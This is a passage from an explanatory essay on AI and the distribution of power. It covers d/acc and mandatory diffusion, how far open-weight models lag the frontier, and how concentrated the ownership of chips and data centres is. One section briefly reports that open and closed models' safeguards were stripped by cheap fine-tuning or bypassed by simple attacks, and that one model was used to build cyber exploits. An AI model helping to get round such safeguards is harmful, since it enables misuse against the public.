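In *Balance of power*, Buterin returns to the idea of making companies share. He describes two forces that used to hold back the largest organisations. These organisations became inefficient as they grew, and their ideas leaked out as employees moved, competitors took products apart and poorer countries learned from richer ones. Automation weakens the first force, because a company can grow without hiring the people who would have slowed it down. Proprietary technology weakens the second, because customers can use a closed model without learning how it works or gaining any power to change it.

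His remedy is mandatory diffusion, meaning rules that make technology spread when it no longer does so on its own. Some existing rules have this effect. The European Union requires many devices to use the same USB-C charging port, which makes it harder to lock customers into one maker's accessories. Bans on non-compete agreements let employees take their know-how to a rival. Copyleft licences require anyone who distributes a modified version of a program to share the modified code. Buterin also suggests a tax that would be higher the more proprietary a product is, and zero for companies that share their technology.

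Another method is adversarial interoperability, a term popularised by the writer Cory Doctorow for connecting a new product to an existing platform without the platform's permission. For example, an app might show posts from a large social network without the advertisements and in a different order. Users could then keep their contacts while escaping the company's control over what they see. For AI, a similar tool might move a customer's stored conversations and settings from one assistant to another, which would make it easy to switch suppliers.

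Most of these measures raise the copying speed in the arithmetic above. They would do little about a president with a robot army, and they might not help against a developer that never sells its best model. Letting customers take their conversations to another service reduces a company's hold over them, but a rival would gain the capability itself only from the weights or the knowledge needed to train a similar model.

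Nielsen doubts that even sharing the code gives most people much control. He could modify his open-source browser, but says that in practice he is "stuck with what I'm given", and he expects toolmakers to gain more control as people depend more on their tools. AI agents can now do much of the programming for a user, which weakens this objection. Nielsen anticipated that reply in 2023 and answered that saying precisely what you want is a rare skill. But people would still benefit from open code they never modified themselves, because they could switch to someone else's modified version.

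### Whether forced diffusion needs a strong state

An authority that can force a company to share its technology is itself powerful. Buterin told 80,000 Hours that many groups would try to seize the global institutions needed to pause AI and use them for their own ends, for instance to ban genetic enhancement. An agency for mandatory diffusion would carry the same risk, since officials could demand the secrets of companies they disliked and exempt their friends.

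The problem is bigger for some policies than for others. Adversarial interoperability mainly needs the state to stop helping platforms sue people who connect to them. Courts gain no new powers when they refuse to enforce a non-compete agreement, and they enforce copyleft as they would any other private licence. A rule about charging ports needs a regulator, but anyone can check whether a phone has the required port.

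To compel a developer to publish the weights of its best model, inspectors would have to know which models exist, including those no customer has seen, and stop the company from moving them abroad. The government would also be tempted to keep the strongest models for itself. Buterin noted in 2025 that safety rules by default exempt a government's own military and the companies that work closely with it. If diffusion rules had the same exemptions, they would weaken private companies and leave the military with the only secret models, which is close to what he fears most.

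So the objection defeats the ambitious version of the proposal more than the modest one, but the modest version does the least about frontier AI. In his 2025 essay, Buterin offers legal liability as a compromise and describes it as a kind of tax on control. Developers could release something they don't control, or keep control and be required to use part of it for the public's purposes. He would also consider holding computer owners liable if an AI hacks their computers and uses them to cause a catastrophe, which would give owners a reason to secure their equipment. Courts can apply such rules without directing anyone's research, but only after the damage is done and only against people who can pay.

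### When defence and decentralisation conflict

Buterin says he wants defence like Switzerland's, not like the castles of feudalism. A medieval castle was an excellent defence, but it protected the lord, and the peasants outside depended on him. Buterin therefore concedes that defence doesn't spread power by itself. A technology must make attack harder and also work for people who don't control a large organisation.

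Email failed the second test. By Buterin's account, the need to keep out spam has let a few large providers dominate email and made it very hard for people to run their own mail servers. He proposes cryptographic methods that could keep out spam without a gatekeeper, such as a zero-knowledge proof, which lets someone prove that they are a unique person without revealing who they are. This is a good solution where such methods exist, but without them a society may have to choose between weak protection and relying on a powerful organization to provide it.

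Buterin replies that a central body meant to protect people may itself be the danger. He notes that research funded by major governments may have caused the Covid pandemic, and that the World Health Organization took years to acknowledge that the virus was airborne. A central body's mistakes affect everyone. He accepts some temporary central control, including a proposed switch for pausing industrial AI hardware, but wants it to apply to everyone equally.

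Nielsen describes a case in which the conflict might have no solution. He calls a technology a "recipe for ruin" if it is trivial to make and could destroy civilisation. He thinks the only sensible policy would be for nobody to learn such a recipe. Keeping everyone ignorant is hard to reconcile with open research, and could require the kind of surveillance Buterin wants to avoid. Nielsen finds d/acc "very sensible" if no such recipes exist, but if they do, he considers it a good start that leaves the central problem unsolved. Nobody knows whether they exist, so supporters of d/acc are betting that defences can keep up.

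### Who would choose to build defensively

D/acc also needs people to choose defensive projects even when other projects pay better. *reply to vitalik on d acc*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that d/acc's success depends on followers building only what meets its criteria and giving social approval to others who do the same. That culture would have to survive long after its founders died. Religions, markets and democracy have lasted that long, but the post predicts that incentives will shape culture more than culture shapes incentives.

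An AI company could easily call its next model defensive. Buterin has seen a similar problem with Ethereum developers. He told 80,000 Hours that when he recommends something, they tend to describe whatever they were already doing as part of his vision, with perhaps 10% changed behaviour and 90% new description.

A related weakness is that safety benefits many people who don't pay for it, so Nielsen asks how the market would have to change. The makers of Covid vaccines captured almost none of the value they created, and he thinks the world would be better off in the long run if they had made ten times the profit. Buterin admits in his 2025 essay that avoiding central control "inherently frustrates many traditional business models". He hopes to pay for open projects with new funding systems such as deep funding, in which human jurors compare a small random sample of projects and competing AI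 models extend the jurors' judgements to the rest. Governments could also pay for defensive technology, as they pay for armies, but they would then decide what counts as defensive.

A difference in how much people trust authority underlies these disputes. Wiblin suggested in the interview that arguments about whether AI will go rogue may hide this difference. Some people mainly fear what would happen without control, and others mainly fear whoever would be in control. Buterin agreed and added that distrust of authority isn't limited to libertarians, since governments fear one another too. Someone who would accept their own government running the world might not accept one picked at random from the major powers. Wiblin traced his own trust to growing up in Australia, where the authorities made mistakes but were broadly benevolent, whereas Buterin was born in Russia.

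## Open-weight models and their distance from the frontier

The best evidence that fast progress spreads capability comes from models that anyone can download. In January 2025 the Chinese developer DeepSeek published the weights of R1, a model that reasons step by step before answering. R1 rivalled OpenAI's similar model, o1, at about a thirtieth of the cost, according to a newsletter listed in *Open-weight models*, a collection of findings from Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress. DeepSeek managed this despite American limits on chip exports to China. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) concludes that such limits can't by themselves stop strong models from appearing, and that open weights bring capability to people who could never have trained a frontier model.

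R1 didn't end the closed developers' lead. Within months OpenAI and Anthropic released much stronger models, though DeepSeek then updated R1 and came close to them again (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, *Beyond the Binary*, 2025). Few businesses came to rely on R1. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues even claim in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (2026) that nobody used it for economically valuable work. They think this changed in summer 2026 with two other Chinese open-weight models, Z.ai's GLM-5.3 and Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, which can do many of the coding and agent tasks that made Anthropic rich.

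### How many months behind

Epoch AI measures how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones using its Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, its researchers took the best open model available and looked for the most recent date when the best closed model was not significantly better. The lag averaged four months. The gap in index scores averaged 8 points, similar to the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

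The "not significantly better" test is generous to open models. The researchers recalculated the index many times from randomly redrawn benchmark scores, and counted an open model as level with a closed one if it scored higher in at least 5% of the recalculations. When they required the open model's main score to be higher, the lag rose to six months.

Mozilla, the organisation behind the Firefox browser, reached a similar figure with a different method. The September edition of Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) uses data from the evaluation group METR on the longest tasks a model can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long they would take a skilled person. Mozilla fitted a trend to each class of model and found that open models reach a given task length about 4.4 months after closed ones. The task length that closed models can handle doubles every 5.5 months,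 so the best closed model can manage tasks 2^(4.4/5.5), or about 1.74, times as long as the best open model can.

Both estimates predate the closed models released in November 2026. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, updated the comparison on 3 December with an index from the testing company Artificial Analysis. Raschka measures the lag from the first day a publicly available closed model matched the open model's score.

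| Open-weight model | Developer | Year | Days behind at launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | Meta (US) | 2024 | 71 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek (China) | 2025 | 130 |
| Kimi K3 | Moonshot AI (China) | 2026 | 95 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Moonshot AI (China) | 2026 | 64 |
| Ergo | Amazon (US) | 2026 | 175 |

Kimi K3.1 Pro, the strongest of these, came out on 4 November. By 3 December it was 93 days behind the frontier, 29 more than at its release, only because time had passed.

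A lag in days measures how long ago a closed model reached the open model's level, but not how much closed models have improved since. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, the closed leader after the November releases, scores 368 on the index, and Kimi K3.1 Pro scores 337. Raschka counts Kimi's lag from 1 September, when the older Fable 5.1 reached Kimi's level, so it would still be 93 days if Fable 5.2 had scored 500.

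Forecasts of the lag have not been accurate. In June, *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026* (Dborin, 2026) drew a straight line through the shrinking gap on one Artificial Analysis index and found that it reached zero on 3 December. On that day, Raschka published the figure of 93 days, based on a different index from the same company. Dborin hadn't trusted the projection either. When he repeated the exercise on 18 benchmarks, the average lag was almost flat at just under five months. Extrapolating from Mozilla's figures would be the same mistake. In those figures, the task length of open models doubles every 3.9 months, and the gap would close in about eleven months if the trends for open and closed models both continued.

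Cloutier and colleagues think straight lines fail here because the gap moves in cycles. A closed laboratory makes a discovery and jumps ahead, then others work out what it did, partly by training on its models' answers, and catch up. They count three such cycles since 2022 and find that open models took half as long each time to match the first closed model of the cycle. Three cycles make a very short series, but the idea explains why someone who measures just after a jump will find a larger gap than someone who measures just before the next one.

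The lag is also longer on some tests. In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) published *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, which put the lag in hacking ability at four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. In October, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* found that GLM-5.3, the leading open model, matched the closed frontier of six to seven months earlier. *How far behind are open models?* compared 17 benchmarks and found a lag of four to six months on those with public questions and eight to ten on those with private ones. A likely explanation is that open developers tune their models more heavily to public tests than closed developers do. If so, an index built mostly on public tests understates the lag.

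The lag between open-weight models and the frontier has not kept growing from one generation to the next. If it had, the accelerationist position would be hard to defend. Epoch AI found an average lag of three months for January 2023 to October 2025 and four months for early 2026, and Raschka's figure for December is back at three. Open-weight models are keeping pace with the leaders without overtaking them, although the same few months matter more when capability grows faster.

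### Price, use and production

By Mozilla's count, the cheapest model with roughly the ability of GPT-4 now costs about a sixtieth of what such a model cost 45 months ago, close to a threefold fall every year. Prices for other levels of ability have fallen even faster. Gomes cites Epoch AI estimates of ninefold to 900-fold a year, depending on the task.

Closed developers have also cut prices, so open models are not solely responsible for cheaper AI. The software company Village tracks which model is strongest at each budget. Its *Closed AI models now dominate the price-performance frontier* (2026) reports that an open-weight model was the best buy at 41% of budgets in June 2026, but at only 3% by the end of October. This is one vendor's scoring, and open models may recover as quickly as they fell behind. Customers get cheap AI either way, but those who move to a closed model again depend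 on the company that runs it, which affects how power is distributed.

Publishing weights also limits what a developer can charge later. In August DeepSeek raised its output prices by a factor of 2.3 to 4.6, which Mozilla describes as the first rise in an open model's list price. Any company with enough hardware can host the same weights and charge less than DeepSeek, which is not possible with OpenAI's closed models.

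Figures on use come largely from OpenRouter, a service that passes developers' requests to whichever model they choose. Google's models had led its weekly count of requests for 51 weeks when DeepSeek overtook them on 3 August 2026. That month, eight of the ten most used models by volume of text had open weights. But OpenRouter handles only 1–2% of the world's language model traffic and attracts users of open models by design, according to TBPN Digest's *Chinese open-source models dominate OpenRouter charts* (2026), so its rankings can't represent the whole market. Traffic at Fireworks, a company that hosts models for others, is a better sign of demand. Fireworks processes over 40 trillion tokens (fragments of words) a day, which Cloutier and colleagues point out is twice what OpenAI's service for developers handled at the end of March.

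Developers use open models more than closed ones but are less likely to put them into production. In May 2026, Mozilla and the research firm SlashData surveyed developers who add AI to their applications. They found that 79% used open models and 71% used closed ones, with half using both. Among users of open models, 51% had them in production, meaning in a product that customers use, compared with 63% among users of closed models. Multiplying these shares gives about 40% of all the developers surveyed with an open model in production and 45% with a closed one, a smaller gap than the 12 points between the two groups of users.

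The gap between closed and open models in production use is wider at large companies. Closed models reach production at 54% of the small businesses that use them and 73% of the large enterprises, while for open models the figures are 53% and 57%. Mozilla, which campaigns for open technology, blames missing tools rather than weak models. Its survey mostly supports this, because only 17% of developers complained about open models' poor performance, while 24% cited maintenance and 23% cited difficult deployment. The most common complaint, at 27%, was the cost of infrastructure, which better software will only partly fix.

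### What the lag leaves out

Every lag figure compares models that the public can use. Epoch AI notes that closed laboratories sometimes hold back their most capable models for safety, commercial or competitive reasons, and Raschka adds that they may have reached a given score earlier in private. If a laboratory used a model internally for five months before selling it, an open model that matched it three months after its release would be eight months behind. This hidden part of the gap matters most if AI speeds up AI research, and outsiders have no good way to measure it.

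Downloadable weights are also only useful to someone who can run them. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026). Even at half a byte per parameter, its weights take up 1.4 terabytes, about the combined memory of 44 high-end home graphics cards. Mozilla finds that the best model that fits on a single server scores 10 points below the top of the Artificial Analysis index, and the best that fits on a single graphics processor scores 23 points below. In August 2025, Epoch AI estimated that models small enough for home hardware catch up with frontier performance within a year. So a company with a data centre may be three months behind the frontier, while a person with a good home computer is up to a year behind.

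People who don't own the hardware to run open-weight models can still rent it. Several hosts can offer the same model, so a customer whose host raises prices or closes their account can use the identical model elsewhere. How much this protects customers depends on who owns the hosts' chips.

Mozilla examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none gave the account of its training data required by the Open Source Initiative, which maintains the usual definition of open source. Users can modify these models but can't rebuild them or easily find out what shaped them. *Reimagining Open Source and Openness in AI* (Smith, Patel and colleagues, 2026) mentions that users found DeepSeek's model would not discuss Tiananmen Square. Someone who notices an omission like that can retrain the model to correct it, but a subtler slant may go unnoticed. By contrast, a Swiss public consortium released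 the weights, data and training code of its national model, and the Allen Institute for AI in the United States makes similar releases, though Smith and colleagues say such projects get less use than large companies' models.

Strong open models come from very few developers, most of them Chinese. Chinese companies built seven of the eight open models in OpenRouter's top ten. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open model, was 177 days behind the closed frontier on 3 December. If the Chinese models disappeared, open models' lag would therefore grow from three months to almost six.

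Nobody can take back open weights once they are published, but any developer can decline to publish its next model. Meta did more than any other American company to popularise open weights with its Llama models, yet Epoch AI lists its Muse Spark, released in April 2026, as available only through Meta's own service. Alibaba publishes many of its Qwen models but sells access to the large Qwen3-Max only through its own service. Other companies have moved towards open weights, as Amazon did with Ergo. If every leading developer stopped publishing, the existing models would keep working but fall steadily further behind the frontier.

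### Which kinds of power open weights spread

Open weights weaken a developer's hold over its customers. A hospital that runs its own copy of a model, for example, doesn't have to send patients' records to the developer. Open weights also make it easier to enter the market for AI services, because a new company can start from someone else's model. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) lists this among the main benefits of release, along with letting outsiders check a developer's claims. Some of its authors work at Z.ai, which has an interest in that conclusion, but critics of open release concede the same benefits.

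Open weights do much less to widen access to the frontier. They spread abilities the leaders had a few months ago, which are enough for most business tasks, but they don't let a country or company train the next model. Gomes, who wants poorer countries to have open models, acknowledges that using somebody else's model cheaply does not give a country the capacity to train one that suits its own language and institutions.

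Smith and colleagues add that the companies that release models keep the power to decide what gets built. They choose what to publish and when, and companies that own popular programming tools influence how everyone else works. Publishing selectively can even strengthen a dominant firm if outsiders improve its technology for free and build their products around it. Tse and colleagues warn that when many products rely on a few base models, a flaw in one model can cause failures in all its descendants at once, and nobody can force the people running those copies to install a fix.

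Open weights limit coercive power less than they limit other kinds of power. They give dissidents a useful private assistant that the state can't switch off, but the state gets the same model and already has the police.

### Whether some models are too dangerous to publish

The main argument against open weights is that a release has, in the words of Özcan and colleagues, "no undo button". The developer of a closed model can watch for abuse, ban a user, strengthen a safeguard or withdraw the model. Once the weights are public, the developer can do none of this to the copies. Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, point out that testing before release doesn't solve the problem, because people can change the model afterwards. Each altered copy is in effect a new model that nobody has tested. Researchers removed the safety training from a 70-billion-parameter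 version of Llama 2, for example, for under $200.

The danger is already real in computer security. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), a study from Anthropic, reports that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time in simulated tests. The same attacks failed against Anthropic's own protected models. Anthropic sells a closed competitor, so its choice of target deserves some suspicion, but Epoch AI reported an equally worrying result in October. Its researchers used GLM-5.3 to develop working attacks from Firefox security fixes that were public but had not yet reached users, for about $1,000 each.

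Tse and colleagues reply that the largest models take a lot of compute and skill to run or retrain, so the extra risk comes mostly from attackers with money. But an attack costs $1,000, which many attackers could afford.

A stronger reply is that restriction creates its own risks. Gomes argues that if governments limit open models without offering an alternative, people will turn to smuggled chips, foreign providers and unapproved tools, and nobody will be monitoring them. In a survey of 302 cybersecurity leaders that he cites, 69% said their organisations suspected or had evidence that employees were using prohibited AI tools. This shows that people get around rules, but not that a model would spread as widely through leaks as through an official download page. Gomes also notes that closed models are vulnerable to retraining. Researchers used OpenAI's own retraining service to break the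 safeguards of one of its models with ten examples, for less than $0.20. Toh and Jain fairly respond that a company can detect such an attack on its own service and cut off the attacker.

Defenders use open models too. When attackers breached Hugging Face, the company used GLM-5.2 as part of its defence, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

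The dispute is hard to settle because both sides care about the lag between open-weight models and the frontier but want it to move in opposite directions. People worried about concentration want a shorter lag because it reduces the leaders' advantage. AISI treats the lag as preparation time, in which defenders with access to the best closed models can fix weaknesses before attackers get similar abilities without safeguards. The lag in hacking ability fell from 6–10 months to 4–7 months, reducing both the leaders' advantage and the defenders' preparation time.

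One compromise is to publish most models and restrict the few most dangerous. Toh and Jain would let anyone download models meant for learning, add identity checks for stronger research models, and allow only vetted organisations to use frontier models, with regulators assigning each model to a category. Özcan and colleagues would make each release depend on evidence that it is safe. Either plan would preserve most of the benefits for ordinary users but leave the strongest models with organisations that officials approve, which accelerationists most want to avoid. Both plans would also need the cooperation of the developers who publish the strongest open models. An American or European rule that stopped Amazon from releasing the next Ergo wouldn't stop Moonshot AI from publishing the next Kimi in China.

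## Who owns the chips and data centres

Anyone can copy a published model for almost nothing, but the chips used to train and run it are expensive, and few companies make or own them. Ownership has become more concentrated since early 2024, while AI has progressed very fast. This is the best evidence against the accelerationist idea that progress spreads power by itself.

### From chip factories to AI laboratories

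Companies such as Nvidia design chips and send the plans to a fabricator, which prints the circuits onto silicon. The most advanced fabricators use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which only the Dutch company ASML sells. The chips also need high-bandwidth memory, which sits beside the processor and feeds it data quickly. Large cloud companies buy most of the chips, and most leading AI laboratories either rent from these companies or belong to them.

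| Step | Serious suppliers | Position of the largest |
|---|---|---|
| EUV machines | 1 | ASML has the whole market |
| Fabrication of advanced AI chips | 1, with Samsung, Intel and China's SMIC behind | TSMC of Taiwan makes the main AI chips of Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon |
| High-bandwidth memory | 3 | SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make nearly all of it |
| Chip design | 5 | Nvidia's chips provide most AI compute, Google's about a fifth |
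| Ownership of chips | 5 | Five US companies own 71%, Google alone about 25% |
| Frontier laboratories | 5 | The five together use under half of AI compute, OpenAI 10–15% |

The figures for the last three steps are for the end of 2025 and come from Epoch AI, which counts compute in H100-equivalents. A chip's H100-equivalent is its peak speed divided by that of Nvidia's H100, so the measure ignores differences in how well chips perform in practice. By the end of 2025, manufacturers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026), Google owned about 5 million of them, and the other large owners were Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle. Epoch AI estimates that the five companies' combined share rose from 63% in early 2024 to 71% by the end of 2025.

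Nvidia's position rests partly on CUDA, the software that most AI developers use to program its chips. Epoch AI describes the software for Chinese chips as "bug-prone, poorly-documented, and unstable", so developers prefer Western chips when they can get them. Google avoided much of the dependence on Nvidia by designing its own chips, called TPUs, and Epoch AI attributes Google's lead in compute to them. Amazon has done the same on a smaller scale. Competition is weakening Nvidia's hold on chip design, but Google and Amazon, two of the strongest challengers, are already among the largest owners of compute.

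The leading AI laboratories differ less in how much computing power they use than the chip owners do in how much they own. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) puts OpenAI's use at 1.7 million H100-equivalents in December 2025, Google DeepMind's at 1.6 million, Anthropic's at 1.2 million, Meta's at 1 million and SpaceXAI's at 0.6 million. The estimates are rough, and DeepMind's figure could be between 1 million and 2.5 million. Much of the remaining compute goes to smaller developers, image and video models, and the systems that choose what people see on social media.

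OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the compute they use. Renting lets a young company reach the frontier without building a data centre, which is good for competition, but some of the companies that rent out chips are also rivals. Google rents chips to Anthropic while selling its own Gemini models. In the spring of 2026, Anthropic also agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, a data centre in Memphis built by Elon Musk's AI company, and part of the larger Colossus 2 nearby, for up to $15 billion a year. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), this was more than Anthropic had spent on compute in the whole of 2025. The deal moved chips from Musk's company, which had the least compute of the five laboratories, to Anthropic, which already had about twice as much.

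### The cost of staying at the frontier

OpenAI reportedly spent over $100 million on training GPT-4, which it released in 2023. It plans to spend about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly three times its 2025 budget. That figure covers the whole year and includes the cost of serving customers. OpenAI divided its compute about evenly between customers and research in 2025, and the same split in 2026 would leave about $25 billion for research and training. Epoch AI estimates that most of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went to experiments, with a smaller part going to final training runs. A newcomer would therefore need much more money than one big training run costs.

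The companies that own the data centres are spending far more. In October 2026, Fitzgerald (2026), in *Follow the CAPEX*, added up their plans for capital spending in 2026:

| Company | Planned spending, 2026 |
|---|---|
| Amazon | $220 billion |
| Google | $195–205 billion |
| Microsoft | $170 billion |
| Meta | $135–145 billion |
| Total | $720–740 billion |

Some of this money pays for things other than AI, such as Amazon's warehouses. The four companies spent $210 billion in the third quarter, 84% more than a year earlier, and Fitzgerald thinks a trillion dollars is likely in 2027.

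The big tech companies may not be able to keep spending at this rate. Their combined free cash flow, the money left after running costs and investment, fell by 70% in a year to $62 billion, and for Amazon, Google and Meta it was negative in the latest quarter. Alphabet, Google's parent, lost $500 billion of market value in a day as investors reacted to its results, according to Chittum (2026), in *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card*. A crash would slow the leaders and might put cheap second-hand chips on the market, but smaller companies that depend on outside investment would probably run out of money first.

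### Horinger and China's shortage of chips

China has plenty of electricity and many strong AI developers, so it is the most likely source of a rival supply of compute. Huawei, its leading chip designer, runs one of the country's largest AI data centres at Horinger in Inner Mongolia. In November 2026 Epoch AI estimated that the site has about 7% of the capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

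Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, reached this figure by counting the cooling units visible in satellite images and working out how much heat the units could remove, and from that how much power the computers inside could use. They left out a group of buildings with too little cooling for AI. They then used Epoch AI's estimates of Huawei's chip sales and of when the buildings opened to infer that Horinger has about 105,000 of Huawei's Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 of an older type. Each 910C counts as about 0.76 of an H100, while Nvidia's newer B200 and B300 each count as about 2.5. Horinger's total is 81,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90% confidence interval of 36,000 to 141,000. Even the top of that range is about an eighth of Colossus 2's total.

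Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates that Huawei's Horinger data centre has cost $6.4 billion so far. That bought less than a twentieth of the compute OpenAI was using at the end of 2025. Horinger also needs about twice as much power per H100-equivalent as OpenAI's data centres. Two other Chinese sites may be slightly larger, so the comparison with OpenAI is a fair guide to the gap between China's biggest data centres and America's. Epoch AI expects Horinger to reach 141,000 H100-equivalents in early 2028, when another building should open.

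The main obstacle for Huawei is American export controls, which keep its chipmaker, SMIC, from buying the best equipment and restrict Huawei's supply of high-bandwidth memory. *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026) estimates that Huawei will produce about 4% as much compute as Nvidia. Even if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much usable memory in 2028 as Chinese factories supplied that year, its output would be about 11% of Nvidia's, according to Epoch AI.

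Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, or about 1 million H100-equivalents. That figure excludes smuggled chips and the compute they rent abroad. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026), citing the South China Morning Post, puts the rented compute at about 1 million H100-equivalents in 2026 and 2.8 million by the end of 2027. Renting could make up for much of the shortage, but foreign owners and their governments could cut off access.

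Control over chips gives a government power even when it owns none of them. The Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank that wants to keep US export controls, calculates that if Washington allowed three million of Nvidia's H200 chips to be exported to China in 2026, China would gain more AI compute than it could make for itself until 2028 or 2029. Beijing restricts the trade too. Tom's Hardware reports that Beijing has told Chinese technology companies to use Nvidia hardware only in their overseas operations.

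Other countries have even less choice. Huawei might have become a second supplier for them, but in September Shilov (2026) reported in *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply* that the company had shelved its plan to sell AI chips worldwide because it couldn't meet demand at home. The United States and China account for nearly all the training compute in the database of notable models that Poleg uses in *Where frontier AI compute is concentrated*.

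All Chinese companies together own less compute than Google, Amazon, Microsoft or Meta does alone, but the best Chinese open-weight models trail the closed frontier by only about three months. Efficient methods and copying have made up for a lot of the difference in compute. A larger stock of chips may matter more for work that outsiders can't see, such as running thousands of experiments at once or putting huge numbers of AI agents on one problem.

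### Why cheaper computation need not spread power

Suppose developers spend $100 billion a year on compute. The leader spends $40 billion and ten rivals spend $6 billion each. The price of a unit of compute then falls from $10 to $1, and nobody changes their budget.

| | Price of $10 | Price of $1 |
|---|---|---|
| Leader's compute | 4 billion units | 40 billion units |
| Each rival's compute | 0.6 billion units | 6 billion units |
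| Leader's share of the total | 40% | 40% |
| Leader's compute relative to one rival | 6.7 times | 6.7 times |

The price drops out of the calculation. If developer i spends Bᵢ and everyone pays the same price p, its share of compute is

(Bᵢ / p) / (B₁/p + B₂/p + … + Bₙ/p) = Bᵢ / (B₁ + B₂ + … + Bₙ)

Developers' shares of computing power change only when their relative spending changes, so cheaper chips alone leave those shares the same. But suppose training a model that can find flaws in a country's software takes 3 billion units. Only the leader could afford that at the old price, while all eleven developers can at the new one. The lower price spreads that ability without reducing the leader's relative lead.

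In reality the leaders' budgets have been growing faster than everyone else's. AI chips have become about 30% more cost-effective each year, so a tenfold fall in price would take nearly nine years. OpenAI's computing power grew about fourfold in 2025 alone, mostly because the company tripled the power capacity of the data centres it rents. The world's stock of AI compute tripled in the same year. Epoch AI illustrates what would happen if this continued. If the top two laboratories have 20% of the world's compute and quadruple it each year while the total triples, their share after t years is

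20% × (4/3)ᵗ

It doubles in about two and a half years and passes 80% by the fifth.

Epoch AI calls this illustration naive, and the trend can't continue for long because nobody can have more than 100% of the world's compute. As the leaders run out of share to gain, either their growth has to slow to the pace of the whole industry or the industry has to speed up. Keeping up fourfold growth at that point would mean more than doubling capital spending every year, from a level that may already be $1 trillion in 2027. Epoch AI doubts this is possible unless AI makes the whole economy grow dramatically faster. The leaders may therefore gain share for a few years and then stop, though by then they would hold most of the world's compute.

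### Extropic's probabilistic chips

Verdon's remedy is a different kind of computer. His company, Extropic, makes chips out of probabilistic bits, or pbits, which are circuits that use the random thermal noise in ordinary transistors to switch between two values. An ordinary chip uses energy to suppress this noise, and more to calculate random numbers when a program needs them. Extropic's *TSU 101* (2025) explains that a user gives the new chip the parameters of a probability distribution and gets back samples from it. Generative AI does a lot of sampling, so Extropic thinks it could run on these chips using much less energy.

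Each pbit on Extropic's latest chip, Z1, takes the value −1 or +1 and is connected to 16 neighbours. Its average value is

tanh(b + J₁h₁ + J₂h₂ + … + J₁₆h₁₆)

where h₁ to h₁₆ are the neighbours' values, J₁ to J₁₆ are the strengths of the connections and b is the pbit's own bias. The function tanh squeezes any number into the range from −1 to +1. An artificial neuron does much the same calculation, adding up weighted inputs and squeezing the result, so Extropic can use groups of pbits as parts of a neural network.

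In the summer, Extropic's *From One to One Billion* (2026) announced that the Z1 design was finished and that early customers would get access in 2027. The chip has about 269,000 pbits and uses less than a watt. Extropic expects it to be up to 10,000 times as energy-efficient as graphics chips "for the right workloads". In September, Extropic's *Z1T* (2026) described small language models designed for the chip. Z1 should use about a thousandth of the energy a graphics chip needs for the same operations, but the models need about ten times as much computation to train to the same quality because each pbit has so few connections. Extropic therefore estimates an overall gain of about a hundredfold for language models.

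The test behind that estimate was tiny by current standards. Extropic compared its models with GPT-2 small, which OpenAI released in 2019. Kimi K3 has some 30,000 times as many parameters. None of Extropic's models matched GPT-2 small, but the researchers extended the trend from their smaller models and calculated that matching it would take about fifty times as much training computation as their largest run. The engineer David Atienza told Communications of the ACM that scaling this kind of hardware to large language models "remains a challenge", and in the same article Verdon agreed that getting from a prototype to a commercial product is difficult and expensive.

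Extropic has working prototypes, but nobody has shown that its chips can run a useful language model. In July, Extropic (2026) announced a non-binding letter of intent for $75 million from the US Department of Commerce. The four largest data-centre builders spend that much in under an hour. Even if the chips fully succeed, they might not spread power, because cloud companies could also buy them in bulk. Extropic plans versions for both small devices and large clusters. Individuals would gain most if the chips made a capable personal AI cheap enough to run at home, as Verdon hopes.

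### Chips that people can inspect

Buterin's remedy deals with trust more than cost. A chip can contain a hidden back door that the open-weight model and open-source software running on it would not reveal. Buterin therefore wants hardware with a public design, made so that people can check that a finished chip matches the design. A hospital or an election office could then rely on a device without trusting its manufacturer or the manufacturer's government.

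Anyone can already design a processor around RISC-V, a free and open set of basic instructions, and engineers have published complete designs for small chips. Checking that a finished chip matches its design is harder. The engineer Andrew Huang has developed a way to look inside a chip by shining infrared light through its back, since silicon is transparent at those wavelengths. But the wavelength is about a thousand nanometres, and the smallest features of an advanced chip are only tens of nanometres across, so the method can confirm that the large blocks are where they should be but can't check every transistor.

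Open hardware is practical for simple devices that protect keys or passwords, where speed hardly matters, but it is a long way off for the chips that train frontier models. It also wouldn't change the top of the supply chain, because a company with a public design for a first-rate AI chip would still have to compete with Nvidia for manufacturing capacity at TSMC. Being able to inspect a chip limits what its manufacturer can secretly do to customers, but it doesn't give them more compute.

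### Training across many small sites

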